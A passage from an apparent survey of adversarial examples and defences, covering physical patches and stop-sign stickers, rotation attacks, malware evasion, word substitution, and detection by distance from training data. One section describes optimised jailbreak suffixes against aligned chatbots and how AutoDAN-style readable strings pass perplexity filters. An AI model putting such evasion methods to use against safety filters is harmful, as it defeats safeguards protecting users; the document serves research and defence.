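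The network VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues put a printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster was much less effective. They suggest that a classifier which must give one label to a whole scene learns to pick the most prominent object, and that the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object.

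The attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the picture, and can share the patch for others to print. But the printed patch fooled a third-party phone app only when it filled a significant part of the image.

### Stickers and glasses

A physical attack has to survive printing, changes of viewpoint and the camera. Printing and scanning one set of perturbations changed their colour values by about 23 brightness levels on average, so a change of one or two levels is easily lost. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore used large changes confined to the surface of a road sign. Their attack minimises

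λ‖M·δ‖ + N + E[ L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t) ].

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, and δ is the pattern. N is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is the average loss for the target label t over many pictures xᵢ of the sign, including real photographs from different distances and angles. Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in each picture. The researchers first let the attack change the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured a few large changes, and then placed the mask where those changes appeared.

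They built two classifiers, one for US signs and one mainly for German signs, and tried to make them classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The table gives the share of images that received the chosen label. In the field test, a phone on a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour filmed the sign.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Fixed positions | From a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | US | 100% | 100% |
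| Black and white stickers | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | US | 66.7% | not reported |

These results come from a white-box attack, and the fixed tests covered only 15 combinations of distance and angle. The researchers also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With more random crops, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one.

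Eykholt and colleagues had attacked a classifier, but a car's vision system first has to find the sign, using an object detector (a model that locates objects in a scene, unrelated to the detectors that flag attacks). *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that object detectors still recognised the altered signs. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool one. Later researchers attacked many other parts of driving systems, including trajectory prediction, lane segmentation and laser-based sensing (Yan and Yin, 2025, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*).

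Printed glasses frames can fool face recognition, much as stickers can fool sign recognition. The first such frames, from 2016, covered 6% to 10% of the face image. Three wearers avoided recognition in at least 80% of their photographs, taken indoors at a fixed distance. Success at impersonation depended on the target, with rates of about 88% or more of photographs for four pairs of wearer and target but only 16% for the other two. In *Adversarial Generative Nets*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) trained a network to design frames that fool the recogniser and also resemble real designs.

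### Why a local check can spot a patch

A patch concentrates its effect in one area and often has sharp edges and dense texture. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes early patches as effective but noticeable because of their irregular structure and unnatural look. A check that examines small regions separately can detect these features.

A defender can also slide a blank mask across the picture and classify each masked copy. If hiding one small square changes the answer from "toaster" to "banana", the "toaster" answer depended on that square. *PatchCleanser* (2021) adds a guarantee to this method. The defender chooses masks large enough, and close enough together, that at least one hides the entire patch. If the masked copies disagree, the defender adds a second mask to each copy in the minority, and accepts a minority answer only if it stays the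 same under every second mask. Otherwise, the defender keeps the majority answer. If the classifier would label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, no single patch up to the assumed size can change the final answer.

Masking depends on correctly guessing the size of the largest patch. An unaltered picture of a small object can also make the predictions disagree, since a mask may hide the object. Stickers scattered across a sign need more masks, because a single small mask may not cover them all.

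Camouflage makes checks based on appearance less reliable. Brown and colleagues disguised a patch as a tie-dye peace sign and found that it kept much of its effect. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers resemble graffiti, which is common on real signs, so a test strict enough to reject the stickers would probably reject many vandalised signs too. Low confidence doesn't reliably reveal an attack either. The US classifier gave the attackers' chosen label only 37% to 79% confidence, but the German one gave it over 85% in most of the successful cases.

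Some physical attacks don't produce a local patch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list attacks that use projected light, shadows and sound. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts a sticker with dots on the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the object. The sticker adds much the same pattern to every picture, so a defender might find it by comparing unrelated frames, as with a universal perturbation.

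### Rotations and shifts

A small rotation or shift of an image is a large change under the usual norms. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height. They tried all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, and counted an image as correctly classified only if the classifier got every combination right.

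| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 31% |

Gradients are less useful here than for pixel changes, because the loss has many peaks of different heights as the angle and shift vary. An attack that climbs the nearest peak often misses the angles and shifts that cause errors. But the attacker has only three numbers to choose and can search by trial and error. Engstrom and colleagues found that a few random tries usually succeed, so a detector that must store 50 queries before it can detect an attack, like that of Chen and colleagues, would often be too late.

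Training against small pixel changes doesn't protect a model from rotations. Adding randomly rotated and shifted pictures to the training data raised the worst-case accuracy on ImageNet only to 34%. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each picture, then taking a majority vote over several versions at test time, raised it as high as 56%.

In the main experiments, rotating an image left black wedges in its corners, which a detector could learn to recognise. An attacker who tilts the camera instead leaves no wedges, and honest users also take tilted photos.

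### Images made from scratch

Song and colleagues generated new pictures instead of altering existing ones. They trained a generator g that turns a list of random numbers z and a label y into a picture of that class. To make, say, a 3 that the target model reads as an 8, the attack searches for the z that minimises

−log P_f(t | g(z, y)) − λ₂ · log P_c(y | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · D(z, z⁰).

The first term is small when the target model f gives the wrong label t a high probability. The second uses a separate classifier c to check that the picture still looks like a y. D penalises z for moving far from a random starting point z⁰, which keeps the results varied. The linear argument that many small changes add up also applies here, but to the entries of z instead of pixels.

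Five people then labelled each picture, and the attack counted as a success only if most of them chose y. It succeeded more than 84% of the time against adversarially trained classifiers for handwritten digits, house numbers and the gender of faces. It also fooled a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool it on at most 5.8% of digits. Of the generated digits that fooled this classifier, 88.8% still looked like the intended digit to people. The guarantee still holds because it covers only small changes to existing digits.

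The generated digits differed slightly from normal data. People shown one next to a real digit picked out the generated one 77% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They picked out PGD examples with a similar attack success rate 88% to 93% of the time. Image generators have improved greatly since 2018, so a defender should not rely on such differences.

### Unaltered photographs

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 real photographs that models misclassify. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 pictures. They removed any that either of two ResNet-50 models labelled correctly in any of ten crops, or for which either model gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 pictures, about one in nine, though some were presumably mislabelled or unclear. They selected 80 by hand and noted that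 they could have found hundreds more.

The errors carried over to models that played no part in selecting the images. DenseNet-121, for example, classified only about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with roughly 90% for people. Some mistakes came from the background, such as labelling a leafy branch as the monkey that often sits on one. An attacker can therefore get effective adversarial examples by downloading pictures, running a public model on them and keeping the ones it misclassifies.

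As a set, these photographs differ from ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the averages and spread of two sets of images in a network's embedding. The distance was about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet, but only 0.99 between two parts of ImageNet. However, this measure compares thousands of pictures at once, and a detector has to work on one at a time. Many of the photographs came from websites where people post their own pictures, so they may be typical of what users upload even if they are unusual for ImageNet, whose pictures tend to be simple close-ups.

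The same researchers built a second set, ImageNet-O, from 2,000 pictures of things outside the classifier's 1,000 categories. A detector that flags low confidence did little better than chance on it. The researchers had chosen pictures on which ResNet-50 was confident, so this result is weak evidence against other detectors.

### A limit on any test of abnormality

Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share e of honest inputs, and a detector flags a share α of honest inputs. Even if every flagged input were one that the classifier gets wrong, the detector would catch at most α/e of the errors. If an attacker sends inputs picked at random from these natural errors, then

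detection rate ≤ α/e.

The ImageNet model above was 76% accurate, so e is 0.24. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 4.2% of such inputs. To catch half of them, it has to flag at least 12% of photographs that are not attacks. The bound holds for any test applied to one input at a time, whatever it measures. Abnormality tests will usually do worse than the bound, because many of the inputs they flag are unusual pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

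Flagging natural errors may still be worthwhile because it prevents mistakes no matter who sent the picture. The bound also assumes that the attacker's pictures come from the same source as honest users' pictures. If they come from an unusual source, the detector could use that difference to flag them.

### Malware and other working files

An attacker can't change each byte of a program by 0.01. Malware classifiers often represent a file as a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. A gradient attack on that list might involve removing one function call, which is a small change to the list, but the malware may not run without it. Adding thousands of lines of code that never run changes the file greatly without affecting its behaviour.

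Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints to replace the norm limit. The attacker must use changes that are possible in practice, preserve what the program does, keep it plausible on inspection, and make sure that simple preprocessing doesn't undo the changes. If φ(z) is the feature list of file z, the altered file z′ has

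φ(z′) = φ(z) + δ + η,

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is a side effect. Adding a piece of code to obtain one useful feature brings in other features that come with it, and these may help or hurt the attack.

Their attack on Android malware transplants code from harmless apps. It evaded both a standard classifier and a hardened version, and took a few minutes per app on average. This is a problem for defences that measure how far a file is from normal files, since much of the added code is itself normal. Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors exploited the same weakness by moving files towards regions dense with legitimate ones. A defender may do better with features that the malware needs in order to work.

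### Changing words and adding strings

Text has no equivalent of a faint change to every pixel, because each word either changes or stays the same. One kind of attack replaces a few words with near-synonyms and checks that the sentence keeps its meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin and colleagues, 2019) used this to fool text classifiers, including ones that label reviews as positive or negative. The result is meant to read as ordinary prose, so a similarity test should not reject it.

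In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks that substitute words in a text. They found that the substitutions often changed the meaning, and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the attacks' checks to match human judgement, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Fluent substitutions were therefore much less effective than the original results suggested, at least with the search methods these attacks used.

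In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) attack chatbots by appending a string to a request that the model would normally refuse. They use gradients to choose the string's tokens (words or fragments of words) so that the model complies. The search does not favour readable text, and the strings usually look like nonsense.

### Perplexity filters

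A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, so a defender can use it to measure how predictable a text is. For a text of n tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity and random strings have a very high one. A perplexity filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold, so it tests how far a prompt is from normal text.

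A long, ordinary prompt can hide a short, improbable string. If 80 tokens with a probability of 1/20 each are followed by 20 with a probability of 1/10,000 each, the last 20 have a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 69. A windowed filter avoids this by computing the perplexity of each short stretch and using the highest, which is similar to checking an image locally for a patch.

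In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), both versions of the filter caught all the optimised strings tested. The threshold was the highest perplexity among a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so those requests all passed. But the filters flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions on average, which is far too many for most services. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) also found that false positives were a serious problem across a wide range of normal prompts. A classifier that used both perplexity and prompt length removed most of these false positives and still caught most of the optimised strings.

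Perplexity doesn't measure what a prompt asks for, so a harmful request in good English gets a normal score. Attackers can also search for readable strings. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) chooses each new token based on both its effect on the target and its likelihood in ordinary text, and the resulting prompts pass perplexity filters.

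## Why adversarial inputs were expected to lie apart from normal data

A test of abnormality, such as a perplexity filter, can work only if adversarial inputs are unlike normal ones. For images, researchers expected this because of the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural data occupy only a thin region of the space of possible inputs. A perturbation that doesn't change what an image shows should then push the image out of that region.

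### The manifold hypothesis

A CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Nearly all points in that space look like coloured static. Photographs are rare exceptions because their pixels depend on one another. Photographs of dogs, for example, differ mainly in a limited number of ways, such as breed, pose and lighting. If 20 such factors determined every pixel, photographs of dogs would form a curved 20-dimensional surface, called a manifold, inside the larger space.

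In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasise the codimension, which is the dimension of the input space minus that of the manifold, or 3,052 in this example. From any photograph, 20 independent directions lead to other photographs, and the remaining 3,052 lead off the manifold.

Measurements roughly support the hypothesis. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 for 95%. A curved surface can have fewer dimensions than the flat space around it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that each CIFAR-10 class has about 20 dimensions, based on the distances between neighbouring pictures. But real photographs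 can't lie exactly on such a surface, because camera noise shifts them slightly in every direction.

### The argument that an attack has to leave the manifold

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector on this idea. They cite earlier work showing that moving an image along the manifold can change what it shows. An adversarial perturbation doesn't change what the image shows, so they reason that it must push the image off the manifold. The training examples lie only on or near the manifold, so the network's answers elsewhere may be wrong.

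This argument has a gap, because moving along the manifold doesn't always change an image's meaning. A slightly tilted 3 is still a natural 3, but a classifier may get it wrong. The argument makes it plausible that adversarial examples lie off the manifold but doesn't prove it, and Feinman and colleagues treat it as an assumption.

Even if an adversarial example does leave the manifold, how easy it is to detect depends on where it lands. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the classifier labels it a cat. Feinman and colleagues distinguish three cases:

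- The altered picture is far from all real pictures of cats. Comparing it with the cats in the training data should expose it.
- It is close to real cats and far from the decision boundary, in a "pocket" of the cat region. This is the hardest case, because the picture resembles the class that the classifier gave it and the classifier isn't near a change of mind.
- It is close to the decision boundary and to both dogs and cats. Distance is again a poor guide, but the classifier may be uncertain. The detector therefore adds a random-switching test, with 50 runs per input.

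### Why training leaves the other directions open

The border pixels in images of handwritten digits are almost always black. If a pixel's value is always zero during training, the weight attached to it never affects the network's output, so training never changes the weight. It keeps its random starting value, which affects the output only when an attacker brightens the pixel.

Melamed and colleagues proved a general version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Training changes each neuron's weights only along the subspace. At any point in the subspace, the part of the output's gradient at right angles to it is, with high probability, at least

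√( kℓ / 2md ) long,

where d is the number of input values, ℓ is the number of directions outside the subspace, m is the number of neurons and k is the number of neurons active for that input. If half the neurons are active and the data fill 98 of 3,072 dimensions, this is about 0.49. The bound doesn't shrink as images get larger, so, as with untrained networks, a perturbation that is small compared with the image can have a large effect.

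Melamed and colleagues also proved that such a perturbation can change the label, and that the same direction works for many inputs, which is another possible explanation of universal perturbations. But the second proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). With the CIFAR-10 numbers above, that allows a network of at most eight neurons, far fewer than real classifiers have. Starting with smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training, made networks more robust in these directions, which is better evidence for the mechanism. The experiments suggest that this may also apply to deeper networks.

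Khoury and Hadfield-Menell approach the problem through volume. To resist every perturbation of size ε, a classifier must be right everywhere within ε of the manifold, in a region they call a tube. Training on perturbed versions of the training images covers only a ball of radius ε around each image. With N training images on a k-dimensional manifold of volume V, the share of the tube inside these balls is at most

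π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · ε^k · N / V,

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. For a two-dimensional surface this simplifies to

(2/d) · (N·πε² / V).

The part in brackets is the total area of the discs where the balls meet the surface, divided by the area of the surface. If these two areas are equal and d is 3,072, the balls fill at most 0.07% of the tube. Most of the tube's volume lies almost ε from the surface, and a ball reaches that far only directly above its own training image.

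A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image, handles the tube better. A point directly above the surface is still closest to training images on that part of the surface, even if it is outside all the balls. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that for two flat, parallel classes, training on balls can require at least 2^(k/2) times as many images as nearest neighbours to guarantee the same robustness, or 1,024 times as many for k = 20. This supports defences that compare inputs with the training data, but the number of images that nearest neighbours need also grows exponentially with k. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also assume that a network trained on balls may do anything outside them, which is too pessimistic if the network generalises at all.

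### Ordinary attacks do leave the manifold

Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of real photographs is, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made a dataset with a known manifold. They used a program to shift, shear, scale and rotate the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. For each PGD adversarial example, they could then search for the closest image that the program could produce from the same letter and font.

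This closest image, π(x′), was almost always the original x. The distance from the adversarial example to the manifold was therefore about equal to the size of the perturbation:

‖x′ − π(x′)‖ ≈ ‖x′ − x‖.

The perturbation left the manifold almost at a right angle. Stutz and colleagues got the same result on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. There they approximated the manifold near each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

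However, harmless random noise would also leave the manifold at almost a right angle, which makes the angle less remarkable. These images have 784 pixels. If the manifold has six dimensions near an image, one for each way of transforming the letter, a random change has on average only 6/784, or 0.8%, of its squared length along the manifold. Feinman and colleagues accounted for this by including noisy images among the normal inputs in their tests.

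An adversarial example can be off the manifold and still be close to it. If the original image is on the manifold, the adversarial example's distance from it is at most the size of the perturbation, which is very small for attacks like Carlini and Wagner's. A detector that measures distance in pixels has to detect such small differences without flagging ordinary noise. One reason to use embeddings instead is that a small change in the pixels can produce a large change in the embedding.

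### Unusual images are harder to defend

More evidence comes from adversarially trained networks. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured each test image's average distance from its five nearest training images in a network's embedding. Attacks tended to succeed more often on images further from the training data. The trend appeared on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), whether the embedding came from an ordinary network or a robust one.

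This supports the idea that training controls a network's behaviour mainly near the training data. The evidence is only a correlation, since unusual images may also be harder to classify for other reasons. But the researchers then changed the images themselves, reducing the contrast of handwritten digits to 70%, and attacked the altered images.

| Digits | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success, budget 0.3 | Attack success, budget 0.21 |
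|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 9.7% | not reported |
| Contrast reduced to 70% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 82.5% |

The smaller budget compensates for the lower contrast, and the attack still succeeded on most digits. Adversarial training had therefore protected the network on digits like those in its training data, but not on slightly paler ones that it classified equally well without an attack.

Reducing the contrast hardly changed the digits' distances from the training data, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that a similarity defence couldn't reliably use those distances to detect the paler digits. The distances predicted which ordinary test images were vulnerable, but they didn't reveal the much greater vulnerability of the paler digits.

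### Errors on the manifold itself

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested the off-manifold theory on an artificial problem. The data were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network trained on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point was on, and it made no errors on 20 million new points.

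The researchers then ran PGD, but rescaled the point after every step so that it stayed on its sphere. Every adversarial example they found was therefore on the data manifold. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors were too rare to show up in 20 million random tests, but a typical point had one nearby.

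High-dimensional geometry explains how both can be true. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.10. For an error rate of one in 10 million, it is about 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles the limit.

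Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one places the poles. The errors are furthest from typical points when they form a single cap around a pole, but even a cap that covers 1% of the sphere reaches almost to the equator.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, for this problem, nothing distinguishes an adversarial example from any other error, so a detector has no sign of tampering to find. If the same were true of photographs, comparing them with normal data could not reveal which ones were adversarial.

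Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres are under-sampled. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, and 50 million points cover very little of that surface. Its codimension is only 1, whereas the off-manifold argument is about data with a very large codimension. Some of Gilmer and colleagues' results fit this objection. Their attack found no errors when the space had fewer than 100 dimensions, and with the same amount of data, a simpler network whose form suited the problem learned to separate the spheres in 500 dimensions perfectly.

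They also found that the limit doesn't explain why errors on handwritten digits are so close to the digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. This closeness may have other causes, such as uncontrolled directions off the manifold.

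On-manifold errors do exist for more realistic images, however. Like Song and colleagues, Stutz and colleagues searched through a generator's input numbers instead of through pixels. But they started from the numbers z that represent a real image and looked for a small change ζ that maximises

L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ),

where dec is the generator for the image's class and f is the classifier. The resulting images differed from the originals in ways that made sense to people. For example, an 8 lost its tail and a pullover lost its collar. Such examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones and usually changed the pixels more. The generators only approximate the manifold, so some of the images were slightly malformed.

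When Stutz and colleagues added training images, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the test error. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, unless the network had undergone adversarial training. On-manifold examples therefore seem to be ordinary mistakes that an attacker has searched for, while off-manifold examples are a separate problem that better accuracy doesn't solve.

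### Close to the correct class inside the network

Many detectors compare embeddings, so they depend on where adversarial examples lie inside the network. In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) studied adversarial examples whose predicted class had changed from the correct one to another. At each layer, they found the nearest training images from those two classes and counted how many belonged to the correct class.

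The share of neighbours from the wrong class depended on the attack. In two of the three networks tested, almost all the neighbours of PGD examples came from the wrong class after several layers. In the third, this happened only at the end of the network. Examples made with attacks that keep the L1 or L2 change small often had more neighbours from the correct class, even near the last hidden layer. Perturbation size may explain some of this difference. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change was 1.46 for PGD and 0.21 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

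These results count against the expectation that an adversarial example always ends up far from its original class. An example that stays close can still be detectable. If the classifier labels a picture a cat but its closest neighbours are dogs, the disagreement is suspicious, and some neighbour scores use this signal.

### Class regions with too many dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues start from the model's idea of a class instead of from the data. They study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start with random static and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio:

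(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

Here λᵢ is the variance of the samples along direction i. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of a single class. Most of the images that the network confidently classifies as cats look like static to a person. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region this large comes close to every image, so a small change to any picture can move it into the region of another class.

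They tested this on 18 networks. The more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, and these regions were further from random static. But even the most robust had a ratio of about 250. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, the samples began to look like recognisable animals.

The correlation is informative, but the participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across directions, which isn't dimension in the strict sense. Strictly, the region has all 3,072 dimensions for any of these networks, because a small enough change to an input that the network labels with 95% confidence will leave the confidence above 90%. Because the search starts from static and stops once it enters the region, samples from a nearby region will keep most of the static's variation. The ratio and the distance therefore partly measure the same thing. The comparison with people is also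 uneven, since people can recognise a cat in a noisy picture that isn't a natural photograph.

Salvatore and colleagues say that leaving the manifold of natural images can't fully explain adversarial examples, because some lie on the manifold. But their findings largely support the off-manifold account, since nearly all of the oversized regions that a model assigns to its classes lie away from natural images. A detector can easily flag static that the model classifies as a cat, because it looks nothing like a photograph, but has more difficulty with inputs in the cat region that are very close to a real picture of a dog.

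The evidence on the two sides is therefore mostly compatible. Ordinary attacks leave the manifold because that is usually the easiest way to cause an error, but an attacker can also find errors on the manifold if the classifier makes any there. The on-manifold examples refute only the stronger claim that an adversarial example *must* lie outside normal data. If that claim is false, a detector may still catch ordinary attacks, but it can't stop every attacker.

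### Practical reasons to compare inputs

Similarity defences have also remained popular because the owner of a classifier can usually add one without retraining the classifier. The detector does need access to the classifier's inputs or embeddings. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists several early defences that used the off-manifold idea, and researchers could build these around existing classifiers.

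Many of these defences also don't require the defender to foresee the attack. Feinman and colleagues criticise detectors that learn from adversarial examples, because nobody knows how well the examples represent future attacks. Their own density score is based on the normal training data instead. However, they combine their scores using a logistic regression, which has to learn from labelled examples of both normal and adversarial inputs.

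Defenders could also apply existing tools to adversarial examples with little extra work. Statisticians had long used density estimates and nearest neighbours to find outliers, and researchers had already trained generative models to imitate natural images.

Finally, a detector largely preserves accuracy on normal inputs. If a classifier is 95% accurate and the detector flags 1% of normal inputs, the system still classifies at least 94% of normal inputs correctly. Purification has a less predictable effect on accuracy because it alters every input before classification.

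### The alternative: adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. It looks for parameters θ that minimise the loss on the worst perturbation within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

At each training step, the defender runs an attack such as PGD on a batch of training images, using the current parameters, and then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. The defender generates new adversarial examples at every step, so the examples keep up with changes in the network. If PGD takes seven steps, each update needs about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

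Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on normal inputs. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way was 87.3% accurate on clean pictures, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary network in the study by Salvatore and colleagues, though the two networks may differ in other ways. According to Stutz and colleagues, the network has to learn to handle noise-like patterns off the manifold as well as the original task. On their artificial letters, adversarial training needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training, so the loss of accuracy may be avoidable with more data.

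The protection also depends on the norm. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against L∞ changes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report that in another team's tests, its accuracy fell to 35% under L2 attacks and to 0% under L0 attacks. They disagree with researchers who called this overfitting, and argue that the classifier had learned exactly what it was trained to do. They prove that the best decision boundary for one norm can be poor for another. For two concentric spheres in d dimensions, the best boundary against L∞ changes comes about √d times closer to the inner sphere, in L2 distance, than the best boundary against L2 changes does.

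Despite these drawbacks, adversarial training has made measurable progress. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defended classifiers. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues quoted the leaderboard's results for four CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2020 | 43.21% |
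| Wu and colleagues, 2020 | 60.04% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 71.07% |

These figures are upper limits, because a stronger attack could find errors that AutoAttack missed. Some of the best recent networks also train on large numbers of synthetic pictures from diffusion models, which fits the finding that adversarial training needs more data. But even the strongest network in the table misclassified 29% of test pictures under attack. A detector that caught some of those errors would still be useful, and a defender can add one to an adversarially trained classifier.

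## Measuring an input's distance from the training data

A defender can test whether an input is abnormal by comparing it with normal examples collected in advance, usually the classifier's training data. Most detectors of this kind work in the same way.

1. Choose a representation φ(x), such as the raw pixels or an embedding from one of the network's layers.
2. Compute a score for how far φ(x) lies from the representations of normal examples.
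3. Compute the same score for normal inputs that played no part in step 2, and set a threshold that flags only a chosen share of them.

To get a false-positive rate of 5%, the defender can score 1,000 held-out normal images and set the threshold so that it flags the 50 most suspicious. This requires no adversarial examples, but it doesn't measure the detection rate. The false-positive rate will also change if later normal inputs differ from the held-out ones.

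### Why detectors use embeddings

Suppose the nearest training image to a CIFAR-10 picture is 8 away in L2 distance. An attack's perturbation has little to do with the direction of that training image, and unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras, a perturbation of length δ therefore changes the distance to about √(8² + δ²). The Carlini-Wagner attack's average perturbation of 0.169 raises it to 8.002, and FGSM's 1.74 raises it to 8.19. The distance varies far more than that among normal pictures, since a plain blue sky has much closer matches in the training data than a crowded street.

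An adversarial attack has to change the network's last embedding more noticeably than it changes the input. A classifier typically computes each label's score as a weighted sum of that embedding, so the label can't change unless the embedding crosses a boundary between classes. Feinman and colleagues also expected deeper layers to flatten the curved surface on which each class lies, which would make distances more meaningful. But the network under attack computes the embedding, so an attacker who knows the parameters can manipulate the embedding as well as the label.

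A score based on distance from the training data as a whole can miss an altered picture of a dog that the classifier labels a cat, because the picture may still be close to real dogs. Some scores therefore compare the input only with training images from the predicted class. Feinman and colleagues altered handwritten digits step by step and found that the digits moved away from examples of their true class and towards examples of the wrong one. A digit usually became closer to the wrong class at about the step where the classifier's label changed.

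### Kernel density

For an input with predicted class t, Feinman and colleagues estimate how densely the training images of that class surround it:

K(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ).

The sum runs over the N training images of class t, and φ is the last hidden layer. A training image contributes almost 1 if it is very close to the input and almost 0 if it is far away, so a low density is suspicious. Without the minus sign, the most distant images would contribute the most.

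The bandwidth σ determines what counts as close. If it is too small, the density is near zero everywhere except right next to a training image, so the detector flags normal images it hasn't seen before. If it is too large, every input gets a similar density. The best value varies between datasets. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) chose 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 3.79 for handwritten digits.

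On CIFAR-10, 92.4% of Carlini-Wagner examples had a lower density than the original picture, but only 70.1% of FGSM examples did. A defender doesn't have the original, so it is more useful to test whether the detector can separate adversarial images from normal and noisy ones. Feinman and colleagues combined density with their random-switching test and reached an AUC of 92.6% on handwritten digits, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on photographs of house numbers.

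### Local intrinsic dimensionality

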